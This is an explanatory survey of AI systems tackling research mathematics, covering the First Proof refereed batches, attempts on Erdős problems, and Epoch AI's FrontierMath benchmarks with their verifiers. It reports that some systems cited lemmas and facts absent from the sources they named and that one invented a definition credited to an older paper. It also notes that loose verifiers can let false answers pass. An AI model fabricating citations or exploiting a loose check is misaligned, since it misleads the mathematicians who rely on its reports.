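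They had proved that it does. In a statement written before the test, Mattingly explained that the usual methods fail because the push is too irregular. One of them relies on Girsanov's theorem, which compares a random process with and without an added force. The three used methods that only require the effect of the string's starting shape to fade in the long run. The work took four to five weeks, and they needed one another's expertise.

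ProofCouncil found a way to use Girsanov's theorem after all. It used the stochastic sewing lemma, a tool for adding up many small random effects, to bound the total effect of the pushes. The contributors had also needed estimates from a lemma of this kind, but ProofCouncil used it differently. By this bound, the pushes are a small enough disturbance for Girsanov's theorem to apply. The theorem implies that if the undisturbed string in equilibrium has probability zero of being in some set of shapes, so does the string with pushes, at a finite time and from any starting shape. A classical argument then gives uniqueness.

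This intermediate result is stronger than the one in the human proof, which concerns only the long run. All three referees rated the answer essentially flawless, though they wanted a better explanation of why the opening lemma mattered. The answer, which cost $313, is the best evidence in the batch that a system can do more than adapt a published proof.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro by itself, which was cheaper, also claimed a complete proof, but only its conclusion was right. In the step it had labeled as key, it cited a theorem as valid for every starting shape, although the theorem holds only for almost every one. The referees thought a non-expert would struggle to find this error.

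### Human effort was a poor guide

Solving problem 6 took Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy serious effort over four to five months. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it for $11, using the same general strategy as they had. The contributors of problem 7 needed only a few hours, most of which they spent trying to prove a statement that turned out to be false. All four systems found a counterexample. None of the systems solved problem 4, however, which had taken Guth the equivalent of a few full working days.

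According to 王, Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, doubted that the unsolved problems were necessarily harder and thought they were further from the published literature. Problem 2 fits this explanation well, but Problem 6 fits it less well because Greene and McCoy had described their argument as rather novel and the literature on the underlying conjecture as thin.

Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team distinguished two kinds of failure. On some problems the systems never found the one clever idea that the human proof needed, and on others they had the right approach but could not complete the details. Problem 4 is an example of the first kind. On problem 10, two referees accepted ProofCouncil's approach, but one of them estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to repair the text.

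### Faults the referees kept finding

The systems tended to prove the easy steps at length and treat the hard one briefly. UCLA's answer to problem 9 explained that (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1. On problem 8, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote clearly about routine material, then covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph that appealed to "standard arguments". Such answers are hard to judge by skimming because most of the text is correct and careful.

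Many of the gaps came with a citation that did not support the claim. For the coin problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro relied on two lemmas that do not appear in the sources it named, and a slightly weaker version of one of them is a form of a conjecture that is still open. ProofCouncil's answer to problem 8 cited the literature for a "fact" that the referees could not find there. They thought it was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. On problem 10, Momus made up a definition and credited it to a paper that predates the concept.

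Omissions were just as common. On problem 1, neither UCLA nor ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited Turetsky's paper, which uses a similar technique and has some of the problem's keywords in its title. The referees found missing or wrong references in more than half of the 39 answers, even though the harnesses included citation checks.

All this takes up the reader's time. Thirty specialists needed two days together to judge 39 answers, and Harvard FAS quotes Abouzaid on one of the batch's main findings, "how hard it is to check these solutions". A mathematician who buys an answer for $12 still has to check it, and may have to check every reference too.

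### The summer community experiment

First Proof also gave the public a separate, smaller set of problems. The organisers planned to release two on 17 June, publish the solutions a week later and add several more problems over the following weeks. Participants could use any system and discuss the results on a public forum. The organisers asked for complete transcripts and a record of the resources used, but they did not check the proofs or verify that no human had helped. This was also the main weakness of the first batch, so the public results should not be grouped with the refereed ones.

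### The October batch

For the third batch, contributors could submit problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof ran five systems between 2 and 5 October, again for 24 hours each and without human input. Thirty reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October.

The grading dealt with two of the June complaints. Referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a correct answer could still get a low mark for failing to credit its sources. Scores ran from −1 to 1, and a system that returned nothing got zero, so inventing a theorem could earn a lower score than giving no answer. An answer counted as correct if its average correctness score was at least 0.5.

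ProofCouncil solved nine problems, and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. MerLean, an academic harness based on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, solved four. Anthropic's Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, solved three and abstained on five. Humanize, based on the freely downloadable model Kimi K3, solved none.

More software does not always produce better answers, since one of MerLean's base models did better without MerLean. Even ProofCouncil missed a problem on geodesic boundaries, which only GPT-6 Astra solved. With that answer, every problem in the batch had at least one correct solution. ProofCouncil was the only system to solve the problems on flow entropy and Tyurin mirrors.

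The comparison between companies is less fair than it looks from the list. GPT-6 Astra, ProofCouncil and MerLean ran with web search, while Siege and Humanize ran without it. The answers were private, so no system could look them up, but a search can still find a useful lemma or the correct reference. GPT-6 Astra also ran at its maximum effort setting, whereas Siege used Claude Opus 5.5 at "high".

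Costs fell while scores rose. According to First Proof, ProofCouncil's cost dropped from about $3,200 to $1,888, and GPT-6 Astra cost less than a third of what ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had cost in June. The rise in OpenAI's score from five to seven is not a clean measure of progress because the problems were new, but the longer limit on proofs gives no reason to think the new ones were easier. Solving the last few problems is still expensive. ProofCouncil solved two more than GPT-6 Astra but cost 52 times as much. First Proof raises the concern that access to computing power could become a barrier to basic research in mathematics.

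Humanize cost about $2,000, and every answer it submitted contained major errors. Reviewers found it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. First Proof concluded that freely downloadable models trail further behind in research mathematics than on general benchmarks, where Epoch AI had measured a lag of roughly four months. This conclusion may be right, but it rests on one model in one harness, and MerLean shows how much a harness can matter.

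Citations improved more than exposition did. The referees found the references adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's answers had a negative average score for exposition.

| | First batch | Second batch | Third batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of the runs (2026) | 5–13 February | 28 May–1 June | 2–5 October |
| Longest human proof | about 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
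| Who ran the systems | participants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Systems | any, including unreleased ones | four, using public models | five, using public models |
| Human help during the run | unverified | almost certainly none | none |
| Grading | informal online discussion | 30 referees, four verdicts | 30 referees, three separate scores |
| Penalty for a wrong answer | none | none | yes |
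| Best single system | no official score | ProofCouncil, 6 of 10 | ProofCouncil, 9 of 10 |
| OpenAI's public model alone | no official score | 5 of 10 for $117 | 7 of 10 for $36 |
| Solved by at least one system | perhaps 8 | 7 | 10 |

First Proof plans a fourth batch for the first half of January 2027. It will test freely downloadable models separately from the leading commercial ones to find out how they fail.

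## The Erdős problems: a public list on which some answers were already in print

First Proof's organisers know that their problems have answers and that the public hasn't seen those answers. Someone who tests an AI system on a public list of unsolved problems can't be sure of either. The best-known such list is erdosproblems.com, where Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects problems that Paul Erdős posed.

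Erdős, who died in 1996, published more than 1,500 papers and left questions in many of them and in letters to colleagues. He offered between $10 and thousands of dollars for some of the answers. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Bloom started the list in early 2023 for his own use, because he found it hard to track which problems people had solved and which they had forgotten. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (1 September 2026) gives a total of 1,217 problems, 652 of them still open.

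### What "open" means on the list

When Bloom marks a problem as open, he means "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it" (quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math*, 2025). Usually at least one mathematician has searched the internet for a solution and found nothing, but an old paper may still contain one if its authors did not know that Erdős had asked the question.

The problems also vary widely in difficulty. Some are central to a field and have occupied mathematicians for decades, while others attracted no attention until the website made them known. Bloom has criticised the use of his list as a benchmark for this reason. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the problems AI solved were obscure and needed only a small change to a well-known technique. So the number of Erdős problems a system has solved means little unless we also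 know which ones.

### October 2025: ten solutions from the library

On 12 October 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search". He wrote that it had "solved" Erdős problem 339 by realising that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes how the claim then grew. Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, reported that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, restated this as "solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and added that all of them had been open for decades.

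Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found papers he had not known about. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". Weil deleted his post, and The Decoder reported that the OpenAI researchers admitted their mistake. It also criticised Bubeck for using the ambiguous phrase "found solutions" in a later post even though he knew what GPT-5 had contributed.

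Some critics also exaggerated. By Bloom's account, GPT-5 had supplied references, and people at OpenAI described these as new solutions. But Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had copied answers from the internet and presented them as its own.

Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, who ran the search together, explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that Erdős's questions are scattered across many disorganised sources, and that mathematicians have wasted effort on problems that others had already solved. Keyword searches often fail here because an old paper may use different terms and never mention Erdős. Within months, AI tools had helped to move about 100 problems into the "solved" column, mostly through literature search, according to Scientific American. Such tools are useful to researchers, but finding a published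 proof is a different skill from constructing one, so a test has to count the two separately.

### Google DeepMind's run over 700 problems

The first large systematic attempt on the list ran from 2 to 9 December 2025. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) gave all 700 problems then open to Aletheia, the harness that Google later entered in First Proof. They counted how many answers passed each stage of checking, which is rare in this field.

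Aletheia checks its own answers in ordinary language, and it passed 212 of them as possibly correct. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant area, quickly threw out the weaker ones, leaving 27 for specialists to examine closely. Of the 212, 12 were too ambiguous to grade, for example because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of those 63 answered the question Erdős meant to ask.

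| Stage | Answers left | Share of the 700 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Aletheia considered the answer possibly correct | 212 | 30% |
| Human graders could give a clear verdict | 200 | 29% |
| The answer was technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| It also answered the question as meant | 13 | 1.9% |
| It was also new, as first published | 5 | 0.7% |

Aletheia's own check was a weak filter. More than two thirds of the gradable answers it passed were wrong, and it may also have rejected correct ones. The team didn't have enough experts to read the answers to the other 488 problems, so nobody knows how many were correct.

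The other 50 correct answers were valid but mathematically meaningless, and many of them were trivial. Most of these cases arose because a technical term had more than one accepted meaning. "Convolution", for instance, can mean two different ways to combine sequences. Bloom's site explains which meaning it uses, but the team had not given Aletheia these explanations. In other cases, a copying error or an omission, on the site or in Erdős's own writing, had made the problem too easy.

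The error in Problem 75 came from Erdős, who misstated his own question in one of his papers. The site copied that version accurately, and Aletheia solved it correctly, though it was not trivial. The team learned of the error only when it consulted outside experts, and a proof in Lean would not have revealed it.

### How few of the answers were new

Of the 13 meaningful answers, five were references to published solutions. For three more, Aletheia seemed to have found a proof by itself, but people had found one before. Problem 1089, for example, follows from an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors apparently didn't realise that they had answered Erdős's question. Problem 397 is a variant of a question from China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

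Feng and colleagues read the logs of Aletheia's reasoning to check that it had not copied these three solutions from a source it had looked up. But they couldn't rule out that the underlying model had learned them in training. They call this danger "subconscious plagiarism", because a system may reproduce someone's idea without any sign of borrowing.

This left two complete solutions and three solutions to parts of problems. The team had once counted nine new results, but the number fell to five as the team and outside experts found earlier work. Quanta Magazine has since credited the project with only four new solutions, along with nine old ones. Feng and colleagues found searching the literature harder than checking the proofs, and they regard their count of new results as an upper bound.

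Their experts judged that none of the five deserved its own research paper and that some were at the level of a graduate exercise. The best was the solution to problem 1051, which the team and other mathematicians later used AI to help generalise into a paper. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems they answered had been open because of "obscurity rather than difficulty", and that the right expert could easily have solved any of them.

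Many of the 700 problems are extremely hard, so a solve rate below 1% may understate the system's ability. But the rate may also overstate it, because the successes came from the easy end of the list and are weak evidence of how the system would do on a problem that experts had tried seriously.

### The first solutions accepted as autonomous

Most of the next successes came from hobbyists and students using public models, which surprised Bloom. In December 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price, who had dropped out of university, started giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. The model made little progress when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they learned to make the problem sound easier than it was. Testers may therefore underestimate a model if they tell it that the problems are open.

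On Christmas morning, Barreto posted a solution to problem 333, which he believed was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved fully autonomously. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had published an answer in 1977. Aletheia had found that answer a few weeks earlier, but Google DeepMind had not yet released its results.

By 4 January 2026, Barreto and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers divide others. Aristotle, a system from the startup Harmonic, produced a Lean proof. This time nobody found an earlier solution. The UCLA mathematician Terence Tao accepted that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on a first attempt. But he noted that the site's users had first had to reconstruct what Erdős meant, and that they had found similar results with similar proofs. Barreto also stresses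 that the argument closely follows earlier human work. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), a retrospective from November, counts problem 728 among the open but minor problems that known methods could solve.

### Tao's log and the missing failures

Tao had started a public log of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. The log is useful because it separates solutions that AI found entirely alone from literature searches and from work that people did with AI's help. He noticed a trade-off in these early results: the solutions AI had found alone tended to be short and to follow a standard technique. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, the log's latest data are from 30 June 2026, so it does not include the major results of that summer and autumn.

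A log of contributions also can't show a system's solve rate, because few people report failed attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao's lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Solving five problems out of six is very different from solving five out of 600. Tao also complained that developers often don't disclose what an attempt cost or how much people guided the system.

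The website *Problem Hunting with LLMs* tries to fill this gap by documenting what leading models produced when people gave them open problems. It lists a problem as "solved" when a model has produced a claimed solution, even if no mathematician has confirmed it.

In May 2026, a second Google DeepMind team reported a result with a known number of attempts. Its agent searched for Lean proofs of 353 statements from the Erdős list and settled nine of them, at a few hundred dollars per problem. Lean guaranteed that the nine proofs were correct, but Adamczewski and Bloom found that the count of nine still needed interpretation, because the statements belong to seven problems and the agent unambiguously resolved only four of these. For problem 741, the answer depends on what Erdős meant by "density". The agent disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, while a third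 version remains open.

### May 2026: the unit distance problem

Before 20 May 2026, AI had solved only Erdős problems that few people cared about. That day, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946 and that specialists had worked on ever since. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart.

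Points in a row, each 1 away from the next, give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a way to rescale the grid that does slightly better. He conjectured that the number of pairs can never grow much faster than n itself, or more precisely, that the best possible number is n to a power that approaches 1 as n increases. OpenAI's model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, with at least

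n^(1+δ) pairs,

where δ is a fixed positive number. The model's proof gave no value for δ, but Will Sawin of Princeton showed that 0.014 works. This advantage is tiny for any number of points that one could draw. The factor n^0.014 doubles only when the number of points grows about 3 × 10²¹-fold, so experiments with small examples would hardly have suggested that the conjecture was false.

Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose extra symmetries produce many more pairs at distance 1. Experts in algebraic number theory already knew the tools that show such systems exist, but nobody had successfully applied those tools to this problem.

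Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper. In it, Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he would have recommended the proof without hesitation for publication in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals. Daniel Litt, who had harshly criticized much of the output in First Proof's first batch, called it the first autonomous AI result "that I find exciting in itself", as Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reports. Bloom and three colleagues soon built on the proof, using related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, on sums and products of real numbers.

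The unit distance problem is far from small, and its solution is much stronger evidence of mathematical ability than dozens of solutions to forgotten questions. But we can't tell from it how often such successes occur. OpenAI said it had tried the model, which it had not built specifically for mathematics, on "a collection of Erdős problems". It published the success rate on this problem for different amounts of computation, but not the size of the collection or the results on the other problems.

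On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten further results from Astra, a model it had not yet released. By Quanta Magazine's count, three of them solved Erdős problems. The results came with Lean proofs, but SiliconANGLE (2026) noted the next day that none had been peer reviewed.

### Epoch AI's test with a fixed budget

Epoch AI built a benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, from the list to measure how often models succeed. Bloom chose the problems from the 652 that were open in August 2026. He looked for the hardest and most interesting ones, and required each to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard.

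The benchmark has 68 conjectures from 65 problems. One problem yields three conjectures because its answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and each possibility is a separate conjecture. The selection reflects Bloom's taste, and the problems are not fully independent. Seven are about Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum), and one new idea could conceivably settle all seven.

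A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It gets one attempt, which ends when the model succeeds, spends $300 or reaches 72 hours. It can write and run programs and search a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, but it has no internet access. A separate program then checks that the model has proved exactly the statement that Epoch AI set, without extra assumptions.

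Epoch AI tested five models and published the results on 1 September. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, numbers 74 and 126. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that at $300 an attempt, the expected cost of a solution is roughly $10,000, which they consider modest for an important open problem.

Epoch AI had to correct Astra's result because its software had underestimated the model's spending. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Astra therefore had nearly twice the intended budget. It also disproved problem 1, but at a true cost of $405, so Epoch AI did not count this result. The correction is fair to the other models but not perfect for Astra, which might have worked differently if it had been shown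 its correct remaining budget.

Requiring proofs in Lean probably lowers the scores, because Lean's library lacks many standard theorems and a model that needs one has to prove it first. The unit distance proof took 18 pages in ordinary prose, but a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive one deep result from scratch. A model could find a correct argument of this kind and still fail the test, so the scores of 0% don't show that the other four models had no good ideas.

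### More attempts and more money

Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at a total cost of more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution.

| Problem | What Astra showed | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets whose subsets all have different sums can be denser than Erdős conjectured | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
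| 74 | If every finite part of a graph is close enough to two-colourable, three colours suffice for the whole | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | The sums of pairs from a set of n numbers must have many different prime factors between them | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | A graph with enough edges contains every tree of a given size | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | For every fraction α from 1 up to 2, some two-colourable graph, if forbidden, limits the number of edges to about n^α | 1 of 3 | $617 |

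Problem 1 is the oldest on the list. Erdős posed it in 1931, at 18, and called it "perhaps my first serious problem". The problem is to find how small the largest number in a set of n positive whole numbers can be if no two subsets have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} qualifies, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is 7 instead of 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Before Astra, the best known construction had a largest number of about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as we like if n is large enough, so the conjecture is false.

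Repeated attempts show how reliably Astra solves a problem, which a single run cannot. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so those successes were not luck. It needed several tries to solve problems 548 and 571, and a larger budget might produce a few more such solutions. But of the 63 conjectures that Astra never solved, Epoch AI had it complete two to five attempts on each of 56, and all 172 of those attempts failed. Astra could not solve most of the list in this harness, at least at these prices.

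Mathematicians have not yet worked out how original the five solutions are. Bloom has written informal explanations of them, which he regards as placeholders until experts prepare proper papers. He chose problems that people had studied closely, so a forgotten solution is much less likely here than among the 700. But a small change to a known method may still be enough to solve a famous problem.

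Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's mass release of proofs that month. These outside solutions don't count towards any model's score because they did not follow the $300 rule. They do affect later tests, because newer models may learn the published proofs, though none of the models that Epoch AI had evaluated by 29 October had training data from after June 2026. Epoch AI can leave out problems that were solved before a model's training ended, which would reduce the set to 51 if all 17 were excluded.

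## FrontierMath Open Problems and AlphaEvolve: unsolved problems that a program can check

A model with the right idea for an Erdős problem can still fail Adamczewski and Bloom's test because it can't write the proof in Lean. Some unsolved problems don't require a proof because their answer is an object, such as a graph, a set of numbers or an algorithm, that a program can check for the required property. As with any unsolved problem, there is no answer key to leak. But the object has to be easy to check and too hard to find by trying every possibility.

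A Hadamard matrix, for example, is a square grid of plus and minus signs in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. The two-by-two grid with rows ++ and +− is one. From 2005, the smallest size for which nobody knew whether such a grid existed was 668, as Eliahou recounts in *A 64-modular Hadamard matrix of order 668* (2025).

To settle this case, a system has to output 668 rows of 668 signs. A program then checks that each of the 222,778 pairs of rows agrees in exactly 334 positions. An ordinary computer can do this in seconds, but it could not try every possible grid, because the number of grids has more than 134,000 digits. A near miss such as Eliahou's grid fails the check, because the agreements minus the disagreements between any two of its rows always come to a multiple of 64, but not always to zero, as a Hadamard matrix requires. A grid that passes settles the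 question even if nobody understands how the system found it.

### How Epoch AI chose its problems

Epoch AI launched *FrontierMath: Open Problems* in January 2026 as a pilot with 14 problems of this kind and expanded it to 50 on 31 July. Mathematicians proposed problems they wanted to see solved, and an editorial board of Bloom, Litt and Dan Romik (University of California, Davis) reviewed them.

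Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes four grades of importance:

- Moderately interesting: the problem is at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it.
- Solid result: a strong researcher in the area would be happy to produce work of this standard regularly.
- Major advance: a typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note.
- Breakthrough: the solution could be one of the year's best results in all of mathematics.

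Many of these problems are not small. For the pilot set, contributors guessed that the best-qualified mathematician would need between one week and ten years of full-time work for an even chance of success. They warned Epoch AI that such guesses might be no better than noise.

Nobody has solved these problems, so the designers test each verifier on easier variants with known solutions, which also serve as warm-ups for the models. In January, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve the warm-ups but showed little promise on the open problems. Sometimes they recognised that a problem was open and gave up. At the July launch, Epoch AI was giving each model four runs per problem, with up to a million tokens of output per run. The models could write programs and search the web.

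The benchmark gives no percentage scores. Epoch AI retires a problem once its solution is public, because later models could look it up. Some problems may also have no solution, or none small enough for the verifier to handle. Epoch AI roughly estimates that this applies to between 10% and 40% of the set, so a model may fail on a problem because there is no solution that the verifier could check.

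Epoch AI hoped that a fixed list would let people compare the number of AI's successes in mathematics with the total number of problems. The list shows how many problems remain unsolved, but Epoch AI stopped displaying failed attempts on 27 June, so readers can no longer see how many runs a solution took.

### Which problems have fallen

In January none of the problems had a known solution. By October, people and AI systems had solved at least these five:

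| Problem | Solved in 2026 | Credited to | Epoch AI's ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypergraphs without large partitions | March | GPT-5.4 Pro, prompted by two people | AI; problem dropped on 31 July |
| A polynomial for the group M23 | by 11 August | six mathematicians, with help from AI | humans (ruling of 11 August) |
| Hadamard matrix of order 668 | by 12 August | three people and Claude | AI, provisionally (ruling of 12 August) |
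| Elliptic curve of rank at least 30 | 20 August | Claude, with two people | human + AI |
| Irrationality of ζ(5) | by 6 October | people and AI | human + AI |

The first solution came from Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who had earlier used GPT-5.2 Pro on the Erdős problems. The problem concerns hypergraphs. A hypergraph is a collection of points and of groups of those points. The task is to build one with as many points as possible, each in at least one group. For any selection of the groups, at most n points may lie in exactly one selected group. For n = 15, the known construction had 43 points. A system had to write a program that beat the known construction by a constant factor for every n from 15 onwards.

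Will Brian, who contributed the problem, had failed to solve it with Paul Larson in 2019 and in several later attempts, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. He called GPT-5.4 Pro's solution exciting and planned to publish it. Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* reports that other models also solved the problem. In four runs each, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 succeeded twice and Claude Opus 4.6 once. These runs came after the first solution, so a web search might have helped. But GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 failed every run with the same software, which suggests the task still required some ability.

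The elliptic curve problem is an old one with a simple output, and it concerns the rank of a curve. On the curve y² = x³ + 1, for example, the straight line through the points (−1, 0) and (0, 1) meets the curve again at (2, 3). The rank is roughly the number of independent points needed to reach all the curve's points with whole-number or fractional coordinates by steps like this. In 2024, Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun raised the record rank to 29, the first improvement in eighteen years.

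Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank* asks for five whole numbers that define a curve and the x-coordinates of 30 points on it. The verifier calculates each y-coordinate, which must be exactly a whole number or a fraction. If no point depends on the others, the rank is at least 30. An internal Anthropic model, working with Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell, produced such a curve on 20 August and one of rank at least 31 three days later. Breaking the record doesn't depend on unproved conjectures, which are needed only to show that the ranks are no higher than 30 and 31.

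### Who solved it?

A verifier checks the object but not where it came from, so Epoch AI relies largely on what the solvers report about their own work. In August, this reliance led to opposite rulings on consecutive days.

The M23 problem was to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose solutions have a particular pattern of symmetries, called M23. The sporadic groups are 26 exceptional patterns of symmetry outside the regular families, and M23 was the only one for which nobody had found such a polynomial. In *Inverse Galois*, Epoch AI had rated a solution a major advance and guessed that an expert would need 3 to 12 months to find one. Huang, Jackson and colleagues gave an explicit polynomial in *The Mathieu group M23 is a Galois group over Q*. One of them said, "The boundaries between the human- and AI-contributed reasoning are not clear." Epoch AI therefore credited the solution to humans.

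The next day it provisionally credited the Hadamard matrix to AI, after an Anthropic researcher had named three people and Claude as the team. Alpöge announced the matrix on X as "weekend fun", along with others that filled all the gaps in the known sizes up to 2,000. *New Hadamard matrices* (Nechita, 2026) reports that some colleagues were annoyed by mathematics where the tweet is practically the whole result. A program can verify the matrix from its +1 and −1 entries alone, but those entries don't show who had the main idea.

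On 16 September, Epoch AI introduced the label "human + AI" for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI, but that AI did not solve by itself. This is more informative than the old labels, which were only "human" or "AI". Epoch AI suggests counting these cases as AI solutions when an analysis needs only two categories, but a total counted that way overstates what AI systems do without help.

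### AlphaEvolve: a verifier inside the search

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses the checking program during the search as well as at the end. A language model writes a program that constructs an object or searches for one, and the checking program scores the result. AlphaEvolve keeps the better programs, and the model modifies them to produce the next round. A construction can improve over many rounds even if most of the model's suggestions are useless.

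*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), by Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, reports the largest mathematical trial. They gave AlphaEvolve 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Setting up each problem took them at most a few hours on average. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), AlphaEvolve rediscovered most of the best-known constructions and improved several.

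The improvements are better evidence than rediscoveries of known constructions, because the language model may have been trained on descriptions of those constructions. Some of the successes were not solutions to open research problems. One was an optimal arrangement of tiles for a 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad question that already had an official answer.

AlphaEvolve's developers designed it mainly to construct objects with a measurable quality, such as a good constant in an inequality. Georgiev and his co-authors say it is not a general-purpose solver. Its search needs a scoring method that gives a slightly better attempt a slightly better score. The M23 problem offers much less guidance, since a polynomial either has the right symmetries or doesn't.

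### When the check is too loose

A repeated search also makes mistakes in the scoring program more dangerous. If a false answer gets a high score, the search keeps it and builds on it. This can easily happen even when the program has no bug. Jenne and colleagues found a single-vertex graph among their AI-generated counterexamples, and a program that checked only the literal conditions would have accepted it.

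Rounding can also let false solutions pass. If the elliptic curve verifier accepted decimals, a system could choose almost any x, round the y-coordinate and present the result as a rational point on the curve. Epoch AI prevents this by rejecting approximate coordinates.

An exact check is not always possible. The problem in Epoch AI's *Apéry-Style Irrationality Proofs via Linear Recurrences* is to find a way to prove that numbers such as ζ(5) = 1 + 1/2⁵ + 1/3⁵ + … are irrational, that is, not fractions. If such a number X were a fraction p/q, then for any whole numbers A and B, the difference B − AX would be either zero or at least 1/q in size. So we can prove that X is irrational by finding pairs A and B that make this difference as small as we like but never zero.

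A system must output a rule that generates infinitely many such pairs, but the verifier tests only the first 650. After scaling, the difference for pair number n must be at most 100 × 0.95ⁿ, which is about 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ for the last pair tested. Epoch AI fixes this limit in advance, because a system that chose its own constant could make any rule pass by choosing one large enough to cover all 650 pairs. The verifier also rejects a difference too small to distinguish from zero, since a difference of zero would prove nothing. A rule that passes could still fail at a later pair, so passing is strong evidence but not a proof.

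Other verifiers are less exact. Epoch AI's *Littlewood Polynomials with Large Normalized Mahler Measure* asks for polynomials whose coefficients are all 1 or −1 and whose normalized Mahler measure is above 0.97, where the record is 0.954. It warns that its verifier is "not exact", because it samples only some cases and rounding can affect the result.

In July, Epoch AI also dropped two problems because their verifiers could not identify correct solutions reliably enough. One was about surfaces with many singular points. Epoch AI had already changed its prompt in June because the verifier couldn't handle one of the permitted methods. The other, about recognising knots that a single crossing change can untie, had been the pilot's example of a breakthrough.

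### When a correct answer matters little

Epoch AI dropped the hypergraph problem in July because, in hindsight, it was not notable enough. The conjecture dates only from 2019, and the lowest grade now requires a problem to be at least ten years old. In March, Epoch AI had removed another problem, for which it had an AI-generated solution, after deciding that no solution would be publishable on its own.

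Epoch AI says that the content of the AI solution played no part in its decision to demote the hypergraph problem. This is plausible, but Epoch AI had promised in the pilot to settle the importance of each problem before anyone solved it, and demoting a problem afterwards weakens that promise. Brian still thought the solution was worth publishing.

Record-breaking problems are especially hard to grade, since a new record may come from a new idea or from more computing power. Epoch AI includes a record only if people have made a serious effort to break it, and it marks the problem as solved the first time someone does. Later improvements don't count, because nobody has spent years trying to beat the new record. By this rule, the elliptic curve of rank 31 doesn't add to the number of solved problems.

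### What a program can't check

The main drawback of the method is that it excludes most proofs. As Romik notes in *About FrontierMath*, a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis could qualify, because a program might check a counterexample, but a proof could not. The problems skew towards combinatorics and number theory, and they may not require a system to develop a new theory. Epoch AI accepts this bias so that it can test many systems without people reading every answer. It decided against Lean partly because it wanted to measure mathematical ability separately from the ability to write formal proofs.

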